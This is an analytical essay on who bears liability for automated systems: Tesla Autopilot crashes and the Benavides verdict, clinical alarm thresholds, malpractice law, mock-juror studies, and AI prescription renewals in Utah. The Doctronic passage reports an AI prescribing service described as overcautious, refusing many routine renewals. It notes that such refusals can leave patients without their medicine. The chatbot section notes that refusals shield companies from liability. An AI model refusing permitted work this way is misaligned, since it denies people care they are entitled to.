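Several defaults support the driver's legal role. Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes those of a 2019 Tesla Model S. Before using Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, the owner had to switch it on from the touchscreen while parked. Each time he engaged it, a message told him to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. If he ignored enough warnings, a "strikeout" locked him out of Autopilot, though he could often regain access by pulling over and shifting into park. Tesla warned in the electronic manual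 that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads.

Terms of use also help the company when customers sue, but pedestrians have not agreed to them. In 2023, a federal judge held four Tesla owners to the arbitration agreements they had accepted, which kept their claims about the company's self-driving promises out of court (Carrier Management, 2023).

The hands-on check was easy to pass without paying attention. NHTSA examined sixteen crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. Where video existed, the scene was visible to the driver an average of eight seconds before impact. In the eleven crashes with more detailed data, every driver had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Four of these drivers had received no alert since they last engaged Autopilot.

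NHTSA later found the same pattern in a much larger group of crashes. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 reported crashes, including 211 in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path, killing 14 people in total. In 59 of the 109 crashes with good enough timing data, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on drivers with a system they could use very freely. Autopilot also discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving, because it resisted their steering and switched Autosteer off if they insisted. Rival systems let drivers correct the car and then resumed.

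These figures describe how the crashes happened. They can't establish whether Autopilot made crashes more common, because NHTSA had no reliable crash rate.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, applied the idea to blame. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human takes the blame when a system fails, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the technology's reputation.

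One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who responded wrongly to a stall. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. American news reports focused on the crew's errors, although Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors. American certification rules treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set time to take over, so a failed handover counts as the pilot's failure.

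Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the Volvo's own safety features in autonomous mode. Those features would probably have stopped the car in time. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and raised the possibility of seeking charges against the safety driver. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

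Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, but she suggests that blame can affect liability. People who believe an accident was their own fault may not use their legal rights. That would lower c, the chance that an injured person makes a claim, before any lawyer has looked at the software.

The concept is easy to overuse, because the human sometimes was careless and drivers have a reason to blame the machine. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed through the wall of a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told the sheriff's office that an automated driving system had been on, and the victim's family sued Tesla in less than a week, according to *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026). Federal investigators then found that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according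 to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

### Does Autopilot switch off to avoid blame?

In the sixteen crashes with emergency and maintenance vehicles, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact on average. Some critics suspect that it switches itself off so that Tesla can say Autopilot wasn't driving, but NHTSA did not give a reason.

There is an ordinary engineering explanation. Phil Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, told Streetsblog California (2022) that engineers commonly design cars to override features such as cruise control just before a collision while leaving emergency braking on. This fits NHTSA's finding that automatic emergency braking intervened in about half of the sixteen crashes.

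Switching the system off just before a crash would also do little to keep the crash out of Tesla's official record. Companies have to report a serious crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, according to NHTSA. The regulator relaxed some reporting duties in 2025 but kept the 30-second rule, as Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains. A bigger gap in the record comes from crashes Tesla never hears about. Its cars send crash data mostly when an airbag or similar device fires, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

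The evidence therefore gives little support to the accusation about motive, but the handover is still useless to the driver. In the Florida crash that led to the *Benavides* lawsuit, Autopilot aborted about 1.65 seconds before impact, at around 62 miles an hour. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have had 0.15 seconds left to brake. Tesla lost the case even though Autopilot had shut off before the impact.

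### A dropped phone in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S along an unlit two-lane road. Autopilot was limited to 45 miles an hour there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car to 62 while Autopilot kept steering. The car displayed a notice that cruise control would not brake. About 66 seconds later, while McGee was reaching for a phone he had dropped, the car ran through a stop sign at a T-junction. It had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no warning and did not brake. It hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

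McGee admitted that watching the road was his job and that he could have stopped if he had looked up. He also testified that he had expected the car to avoid a parked vehicle. He had received 23 strikeouts in the three months he had owned the car. On his last trip he had already received one and was one chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this and did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. It also let him engage Autopilot on a kind of road for which, according to its own manual, the system was not intended.

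Tesla asked Bloom to end the case before trial. She dismissed the manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation claims but let the design and warning claims go to a jury. She thought McGee's carelessness didn't automatically make him solely responsible, and that owners might struggle to find the risks described in a manual on a touchscreen, according to *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025).

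In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash, the first federal jury verdict on such a crash. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for the Benavides estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. Assuming Tesla expected to pay either nothing or $243 million, refusing made financial sense only if it put its chance of losing below about 25%.

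Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. Tesla argues that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026. They want the court to reverse the judgment or, failing that, to cut the punitive award to three times the compensation. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

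Electrek puts the victims' full losses at about $129 million, which allows a comparison with what Tesla would pay under each result.

| Result of the appeal | Tesla pays | Compared with the victims' losses |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $242.6 million | 188% |
| Punitive damages cut to three times compensation | $170.4 million | 132% |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | 33% |
| Judgment for Tesla | $0 | 0% |

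Without punitive damages, a change that prevented this crash would have saved Tesla only a third of the cost of the harm. The other two thirds, about $86 million, was McGee's share. He settled with the victims earlier, but very few drivers could pay anything close to that amount, so putting fault on a driver often leaves the victim with the loss. In this case, the punitive award is larger than McGee's share.

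The plaintiffs said the Tesla lacked three things: limits on where Autopilot would work, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside its lane. The best argument for Tesla is that none of these was standard in 2019 and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed jointly with a trade association for insurers and two other groups, makes this argument. It also warns that braking for objects beside the road would cause false stops, and that companies will abandon safety features if including one exposes them to lawsuits for leaving out others.

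The objection to roadside braking is serious. The objection to the other two features is weaker, because General Motors had sold both since 2017 in Super Cruise, which worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check the driver's attention. Even so, the plaintiffs' experts conceded that disabling Autopilot on that road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone anyway.

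### Two settlements

Tesla has since settled two other cases over deaths. In one, a Model Y using Full Self-Driving killed Johna Story, 71, in November 2023 after she got out of her car on an Arizona highway to direct traffic around an earlier crash. Hers was the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that Tesla settled with her daughter on undisclosed terms, which became known in late June 2026. NHTSA has stepped up the investigation that her death prompted. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect that glare, dust or fog had impaired its cameras until immediately before impact, too late to warn a driver who was relying on it.

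The second settlement, in September 2026, concerned the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a fire truck in California in 2023 with Autopilot on. The judge had found the name Autopilot "plausibly misleading" and cleared the way for a jury trial that would have examined Elon Musk's statements about the system, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*.

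A settlement costs Tesla money, so it still adds to the company's incentive to prevent crashes. But no jury sees the internal documents, and because the terms are confidential, other companies and their insurers can't learn what such a death costs. Evidence can be hard to get even when a case goes to trial. In October 2025, Judge Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after an outside researcher recovered *Benavides* crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

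### What Tesla changed

| Date | Change | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | More prominent warnings and suspensions for repeated inattention, through a recall of about 2 million cars | Federal regulator |
| March 2024 | "Full Self-Driving Beta" became "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" | Unclear, with a state case over the name pending |
| Mid-2024 | In Full Self-Driving, a cabin camera largely replaced the hands-on check | Convenience for drivers, and perhaps better monitoring |
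| Early 2026 | Tesla stopped using the name "Autopilot" to market its cars in California | State regulator |

The recall has the clearest cause. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) records that Tesla filed it after the agency had discussed its findings with the company. This was more than a year before Tesla lost the *Benavides* trial. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought the recall's new rules would probably have suspended McGee from using Autopilot before the crash. But NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall worked, and noted 20 crashes involving cars that already had the fix.

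NHTSA had also objected to the name Autopilot because it suggests that the driver is not in control, while competitors use words such as "assist". There is limited evidence that the name confused people. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. California's motor vehicles department tried to take away Tesla's licence to sell cars there, partly over its product names (Fortune, 2025). Tesla avoided a halt to its California sales in February 2026, after it dropped the name Autopilot from its marketing (Claims Journal, 2026). By then it had also stopped fitting Autosteer as standard on new American cars, which gave buyers who wanted it a reason to subscribe to Full Self-Driving.

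Limits on where drivers can use these systems have changed least. After a fatal crash in 2016, federal accident investigators recommended that carmakers restrict the systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla had capped Autopilot's speed on some roads, but even after the 2023 recall it did not confine the system to the highways named in its manual. A restriction would be easy to program but would take away a feature that customers like. Lawsuits have probably mattered more for the evidence they exposed than for any design changes traceable to them. Tesla's allies have also tried to change the law, but a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March 2026.

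### Mercedes-Benz takes the blame, in traffic jams

Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, in Germany in 2022 and said that it would take responsibility for crashes the system caused. The driver can watch a film while Drive Pilot is on, but still has to take over within about ten seconds when asked and can be liable for failing to do so.

The conditions were narrow. At first the car had to be on an approved stretch of motorway, in heavy traffic and decent weather, at no more than 60 kilometres an hour. In Nevada and California, where Mercedes won approval in 2023, the limit was 40 miles an hour. A company that pays for crashes might want such limits. Suppose, for example, that drivers pay 5 cents a mile for a feature that causes 1 cent of harm per mile in motorway traffic jams and 10 cents on other roads.

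| Company's profit per mile | Motorway traffic jams | Other roads |
|---|---|---|
| If it pays for all of the harm | 4 cents | −5 cents |
| If it pays for a tenth of the harm | 4.9 cents | 4 cents |

A company that pays for all the harm from crashes with the feature on will switch it off outside traffic jams, while one that leaves most of the cost with drivers will let it run everywhere. Switching it off is the right result unless people drive even worse without the feature. If unaided drivers caused 12 cents of harm per mile on the other roads, the restriction would make those roads more dangerous. The company would still impose it, because it pays for the crashes that happen with the feature on and earns nothing for those the feature prevents.

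It is less clear whether liability set Drive Pilot's limits. International rules capped such systems at 60 kilometres an hour until 2023, so Mercedes could not go faster at first. The rules then allowed 130, but Mercedes went only to 95, and not until 2025. Caution about liability could explain that, but so could the difficulty of detecting a stationary object far enough ahead at high speed. In early 2026 Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class, reportedly because of high costs and weak demand, and concentrated on a supervised Level 2 system that works on many more roads. Customers apparently preferred a car that does more of the driving under their supervision to one that relieves them of responsibility for driving in a traffic jam.

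### Cheaper miles with the system on

In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced that it would charge Tesla owners about half as much per mile when Full Self-Driving was engaged, starting in Arizona. Lemonade gets data from the car showing whether the software or the human was driving. An owner who drives 10,000 miles a year at 10 cents a mile would save about $250 by using the system for half of those miles.

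The discount pays the owner for engaging the system, whether or not he watches the road while it is on. It also gives him a small reason to use it where it works badly, such as in low sun. Lemonade has its own money at stake if assisted miles turn out to be dangerous, which makes its price more informative than a carmaker's advertisement. But an insurer can be right about the price and wrong about the cause. Suppose claims run at 1 per million miles on highways and 3 on city streets, whoever is driving. If 80% of assisted miles and 30% of manual miles are on highways, the rates are

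Assisted: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 claims per million miles

Manual: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4 claims per million miles.

This owner's assisted miles produce 42% fewer claims even though the system has prevented no crashes, so paying the owner to use it more would not make anyone safer. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported little evidence that supervised systems from BMW and Nissan prevented crashes. Tesla's newer software may do better, but the large reductions Waymo achieved without a driver don't show how a supervised system performs when its driver is inattentive.

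The insurer also has to decide who was driving when the system hands over control just before a crash. If it looks only at the moment of impact, it will classify a crash like McGee's as manual, and assisted miles will look safer than they are. It could avoid this by using a 30-second window like NHTSA's, which counts a crash as assisted if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. To reward attention as well, the insurer would need to know where the driver was looking, which the cabin camera could record if owners were willing to share the data.

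## Clinical AI: warning thresholds and who answers for a miss

Most AI in hospitals advises doctors and nurses, who make the decisions and remain responsible for them, much as a driver remains responsible for a Tesla on Autopilot. One common kind estimates each patient's risk of a dangerous condition and raises an alarm when the risk passes a threshold. If the threshold is too high, the system misses sick patients, and if it is too low, staff waste time on healthy ones. The best threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake, which are very different for the vendor, the clinician and the patient.

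### When an alarm is worth raising

Suppose that a patient has the disease with probability p. Silence risks a miss, or false negative, which costs C_FN, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. An alarm risks a false positive, which costs C_FP, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. The system should raise the alarm when silence costs more:

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Solving for p gives the threshold:

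p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The formula assumes that the system's probabilities are accurate and that a correct alarm comes in time to prevent the harm.

The figures in the table are illustrative. In health terms, a false alarm costs $500 in tests and worry, and a miss costs $50,000. The vendor loses $500 of future business when a false alarm annoys the hospital, but only $5,000 from a miss, because few patients sue and someone other than the vendor usually pays those who do. The clinician loses $100 of her time on a false alarm and faces a $200,000 loss from a miss.

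| Whose costs | False alarm | Miss | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients and the health service | $500 | $50,000 | 1% |
| Vendor | $500 | $5,000 | 9% |
| Clinician | $100 | $200,000 | 0.05% |

For a patient with a 5% risk, an alarm prevents $2,500 of expected harm at an expected cost of $475. But it saves the vendor only $250, so a vendor that considered only its own costs would not flag the patient. For a patient with a 0.2% risk, the clinician would want an alarm because it spares her an expected loss of $400 for about $100 of her time. But the alarm would prevent only $100 of expected harm to the patient, at a cost of $499.

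A clinician's preferred threshold depends only on the ratio of her losses from the two kinds of mistake. If a reform halved both losses, her threshold would not change.

### How hospitals choose a threshold

The best-documented alarms are for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat within hours. In 2016, *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* described a system that raised an alarm when a patient's risk reached 5%. The team chose that cutoff to avoid "alert fatigue", in which staff ignore alarms because so many are false. Clinicians had already stopped engaging with an earlier screening process for that reason. The team accepted that the system would catch 76% of cases, below the 80% target. By the formula, a 5% threshold is right if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

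A more recent evaluation, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, covered 31,951 hospital stays, 1,049 of them with sepsis. With the threshold at a score of 25, the system flagged 62% of the sepsis cases and gave six false alerts for every true one, so fewer than 15% of flagged patients had sepsis. A patient right at the threshold presumably had a lower risk still. The threshold therefore makes sense if a miss does at least six times as much harm as a false alarm. In the illustrative health costs, the ratio was a hundred. The real ratio could well be lower than that, because nurses notice many septic patients without an alarm and each false alert makes staff less likely to respond to the next.

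*Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* (2024) tested a rule that sounds an alert only after several warnings within a set period. Compared with alerting at every warning, the rule cut the share of patients without sepsis who triggered an alert from 20% to 3%, but raised the share of septic patients it missed from 7% to 12%. Where 3% of patients have sepsis, the rule avoids about 111 false alarms for each extra missed case, which is just worth it if a false alarm costs $500 and a missed case costs $50,000. Where 20% have sepsis, it avoids only about 14, and patients would be better off if the system alerted at every warning.

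These teams justify a higher threshold by the burden of false alarms, not the cost of lawsuits. Evidence is lacking that any vendor has set a threshold based on its own legal costs. Such a practice would also be hard to detect because, as *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (2026) points out, a hospital short of nurses or beds has a legitimate reason to tolerate more misses. A regulator would learn more by asking what costs the vendor assumed for a miss and a false alarm, and where it got those figures.

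### Doctor, hospital or vendor

A doctor is negligent if her treatment falls below the standard of care, which American courts have traditionally based on what other doctors in her specialty do. In 2019 the law professors Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen warned that this rule could discourage doctors from using AI well. A doctor who gave the usual treatment would avoid liability even if the AI had correctly recommended something else, so it was safest to use AI only to confirm what she already planned to do. *Artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2024), an Italian review, repeats the concern.

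The malpractice standard may be changing. The latest *Restatement* on malpractice (2024), a summary of American law that courts often follow, bases the standard on what doctors regard as competent care and allows for common practice to fall short of it. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, highlights the change in her training slides, *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*. If an AI tool clearly outperforms doctors working alone, a doctor who doesn't use it may eventually need to show more in her defence than that her colleagues don't use it.

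Hospitals are liable for their employees' negligence. They also owe patients duties of their own, including keeping equipment safe and setting adequate rules for care, according to *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* (2022). A hospital that never checked whether an alarm worked on its own patients could therefore be liable even if every nurse had acted reasonably.

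The vendor is the hardest of the three to sue. Courts have hesitated to treat software as a product, and most states require the plaintiff to show that a safer design was available. Plaintiffs may also face preemption, which bars state injury claims over certain medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed. The Supreme Court applied preemption in 2008 to devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review, but in 1996 it had largely refused to apply it to devices that took an easier route, based on similarity to an existing device. Most AI tools take this easier route.

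For *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) searched 803 court cases and found 51 rulings on physical injuries involving software of any kind. Patients often lost because they could show that the software had made an error but not what was wrong with its design. Some did better, as in *Lowe v. Cerner*, where the court upheld a claim that a confusing screen had led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't.

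In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023), heart-screening software classified a young man with a family history of heart defects as "normal", and he died weeks later. The claim against his doctors went forward because they should arguably have questioned the result. The court dismissed an ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because its licence gave doctors the final decision. That term helped protect the company from the claim, even though the doctors had followed the software's wrong answer.

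Contracts can also move the cost back to the vendor. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to demand indemnity, a promise that the developer will pay for errors in the software's output while the hospital pays for misuse. They think hospitals have the bargaining power to get it. If such a clause raised the hypothetical vendor's cost of a miss from $5,000 to $20,000, its preferred threshold would fall from 9% to 2.4%. It would stay above 1% because an indemnity covers only what the hospital has to pay, and most injured patients never claim.

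Mello and Guha also suggest that hospitals match their monitoring of each tool to its liability risk, which depends on the chance of an error, the chance that someone catches it, the potential harm, and the chance that an injured patient would win compensation. For the last factor, Mello's slides list "patient characteristics" that attract plaintiffs' lawyers. This is sensible advice for a hospital's lawyers, but a hospital that relied on it to decide which tools to check would pay less attention to those used on old and poor patients, who rarely sue.

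Doctors elsewhere also carry most of the responsibility. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2020) found courts in the UK and Ireland reluctant to hold developers liable. According to *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* (2026), doctors in the EU must meet the standard of their specialty, but nobody has yet settled what that requires of a doctor using AI.

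### What mock jurors make of a missed flag

Researchers have turned to experiments because there are so few real cases. Michael Bernstein and colleagues published the best-known one in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. They gave more than 1,300 members of the public two invented lawsuits against a radiologist, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. Participants read one of five versions and decided whether the radiologist was liable. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed.

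| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

In the remaining version, AI found the bleed and participants learned how often it raises false alarms. Bernstein says people who know AI makes mistakes have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it.

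Some of the extra blame is reasonable, since a flag gives the radiologist a reason to look again, but some may be hindsight. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (2016) quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once somebody points out an abnormality, jurors can see it too and struggle to excuse the expert who didn't. A correct AI flag could have the same effect.

A follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, tested whether radiologists would face less legal risk if they looked at a scan before seeing the AI's result as well as after. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who overruled a correct AI flag and missed a brain bleed. The patient then received a drug that made bleeding more dangerous and suffered permanent brain damage. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the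 flag, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when she had looked both before and after.

The patient's injury was the same in both versions, so the second reading reduced only the radiologist's liability. Payments in radiology cases averaged $344,197 between 2010 and 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*. At that average, a drop of 22 percentage points would save about $75,000 per case that reaches a jury. If one scan in 10,000 led to a trial, the saving would be $7.50 a scan, which probably wouldn't pay for the radiologist's time. A hospital's decision to require two readings should therefore depend mostly on whether they catch more bleeds, which the experiment did not measure.

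Both experiments used short written cases, as did the earlier studies of mock jurors and judges. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

### Obeying the machine or doing without it

A radiologist who knew these results would have a reason to accept every flag. Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that "this will be used against you" if you overrule the AI and are wrong. Baird expects patients to face needless scans, tests and anxiety as a result. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), an earlier experiment with 2,000 American adults, similarly found that people judged doctors less harshly when they had accepted the AI's advice, even if the advice departed from standard care.

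*Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (2024) describes running AI on 25,104 chest X-rays that radiologists had already reported. The AI's findings differed from 5,289 of the reports. A radiologist working for the vendor reviewed the discrepancies, and the hospitals confirmed 35 relevant misses, or one for every 151 discrepancies. If hospitals had ordered a $500 follow-up for each discrepancy, they would have spent about $75,500 per miss found. That is too much if a miss does $50,000 worth of harm to the patient's health, but a radiologist who expected to lose $200,000 over a miss would think it worthwhile. Having another radiologist check the discrepancies first, as the researchers did, is presumably much cheaper.

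A radiologist could instead avoid the tool, so that no flag exists for a lawyer to find. The mock jurors' answers suggest this would usually be a mistake. Take 100 bleeds that she would miss working alone, and suppose that every patient sues. Without AI, she loses about 56 cases. Now suppose that AI flags 80 of the bleeds, and that she accepts 60 of those flags and overrules 20. That leaves 40 misses, and she loses

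20 × 0.75 + 20 × 0.50 = 25 cases.

The tool would increase her losses only if she overruled more than 61 of the 80 correct flags. The calculation leaves out the false flags she has to deal with and assumes the AI doesn't make her less attentive to the bleeds it misses.

Fear of lawsuits may still drive some doctors away. *Radiologist burnout* (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of breast imaging specialists named lawsuits as a source of stress. Some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently with the images. Mello advises hospitals to record the AI's output and the doctor's reasons for rejecting it, which gives a careful radiologist a defence and an injured patient some evidence. A hospital that cared only about limiting the patient's evidence would delete the AI's findings.

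### An eye test with no doctor to blame

A few companies have offered to carry the liability themselves. Digital Diagnostics sells LumineticsCore, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can blind people with diabetes. A trained operator takes two photographs of each eye, and the system gives a diagnosis within 30 seconds without a specialist's review, according to Digital Diagnostics' *LumineticsCore*. In a brochure, the company promises that it "assumes liability for the performance of its AI algorithms". The system carried malpractice insurance soon after its launch, according to *Introducing Artificial Intelligence Training in Medical Education* (2019).

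LumineticsCore has the very narrow task of deciding whether a patient has one disease beyond its mild stage. In a trial of 900 patients, it caught 87.2% of those who did and cleared 90.7% of those who didn't, according to Retinal Physician. If 20% of patients have disease that advanced, the system will miss about 26 people in every 1,000 it screens and send 74 to a specialist unnecessarily. The company and its insurer could therefore estimate the number of errors before the company sold any tests.

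Liability may not explain why the product is so narrow, since the FDA clears a device only for a stated use. The company's promise covers only the algorithm's performance, so a clinic might still be responsible for poor photographs or for never telling the patient the result. Even so, no doctor checks the diagnosis, so the company has given up the easiest person to blame if it is wrong.

### Four-dollar prescriptions in Utah

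Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew a prescription for $4 through Doctronic, an AI service that the state has exempted from some of its rules for a trial. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the plan's three phases. In the first, Doctronic's doctors check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions go to the pharmacy. In the second, they check the next 1,000 after the prescriptions have gone. In the third, the system works alone and refers only certain cases to a doctor.

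Fortune (2026) reported that Doctronic bought malpractice insurance that covers the AI and would hold it to the same legal standard as a doctor. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK, "We will take the risk." But Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state objected to both clauses.

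Such a cap could greatly affect the system's design. Suppose referring a doubtful renewal to a doctor costs $20 and a wrong renewal does $50,000 of harm. A company that paid for all of the harm would refer any case with a risk above 0.04%. If it never had to pay more than $200, it would save money by referring only cases with a risk above 10%.

A later presentation by the State of Utah lists new terms "to clarify liability" among the pilot's improvements. But according to Nonalgorithmic, researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August still described terms that capped damages and denied any doctor–patient relationship. They also found that the state had excused Doctronic from the usual duty to keep and supply each patient's medical record, which an injured patient would need as evidence. Doctronic's current *Terms of Service* still send most disputes to individual arbitration unless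 the customer opts out.

The service excludes controlled drugs, injections and short courses of antibiotics, and it cannot start or change a treatment. According to the policy office's memo, the service also excludes drugs that need routine blood tests, but Nonalgorithmic names two on the list that do, one for the thyroid and one for heart failure. The office proposed further limits in May, including removing the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and asking people on blood thinners about signs of bleeding before each renewal. Most of the documented restrictions came from the state or its clinical advisers. Any conditions the malpractice insurer set are not public.

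Doctronic received 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. In its presentation, the state calls the system generally overcautious, "which is good". But too much caution can also harm patients. The policy office cites an estimate that links 125,000 American deaths a year to people not taking their medicine. A patient who gives up after the AI refuses her request is unlikely to sue, so liability gives the company more reason to avoid a wrong renewal than a wrong refusal.

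It isn't yet clear that the company has replaced the doctor as the one who answers for a mistake. In March, 11 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for a halt, but the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that a doctor was still doing so in July, when the company expected to move to full automation soon. Doctronic's terms call the service "physician-authorized". Mello told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether the company would bear a prescribing doctor's responsibility, mostly because no one has brought the question to them. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that the state had gone ahead anyway and added pilots with three more companies by October.

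### What malpractice insurers cover

The new exclusions for generative AI that Jergler described belong to general liability policies, but doctors rely mainly on malpractice insurance. Insurers had not revised their malpractice policies for AI in 2023, according to the law firm Covington (2023). In a survey by the American Medical Association, doctors' main worry about AI was whether those insurers would pay. In October 2025 The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics (2025) that it had no AI exclusion and would defend a doctor if AI played a role in a claim, though it was reviewing its policy wording.

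One insurer's statement is weak evidence about a whole market, but if it is typical, doctors have cover and their insurers do little to influence which tools they use or how. An insurer that set conditions could ask for evidence that an alarm works on the hospital's own patients, which would help everyone. It could also press doctors to follow every flag. A malpractice insurer pays for a missed bleed but not for the unnecessary scans that follow a false alarm, so it would tend to prefer a threshold closer to the clinician's 0.05% than to the patient's 1%.

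## Chatbots that answer health and crisis questions

Many people now take medical questions to a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, with no doctor or nurse in between. If the answer is wrong, the company behind the chatbot can't blame a clinician for failing to catch it. But four defaults can lower what the company might owe. A disclaimer that the chatbot is not a doctor makes it harder for users to argue that they had good reason to rely on its answers. A referral to a doctor or crisis line leaves a record of sensible advice. A refusal leaves no bad advice to sue over. Limits for minors keep out the users whose injuries would anger a jury most.

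All four can protect users as well, so their presence is weak evidence about the company's reasons. Their timing is more informative.

### Disclaimers disappeared as use grew

For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) collected 500 medical questions that people commonly type into search engines, with 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, drugs, mental health and test results. Between February and April 2025, they asked each of 17 language models every question three times, then searched the answers for statements that the model was not a medical professional.

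| Year of the model | Models tested | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The decline was less steady than the table suggests. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers, while the other eight models averaged about 1.3%, so most developers' models rarely gave one by then. The study also reports that disclaimers on medical images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit the study's detailed results, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers on 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type. The average for the four 2025 models should be about 10%.

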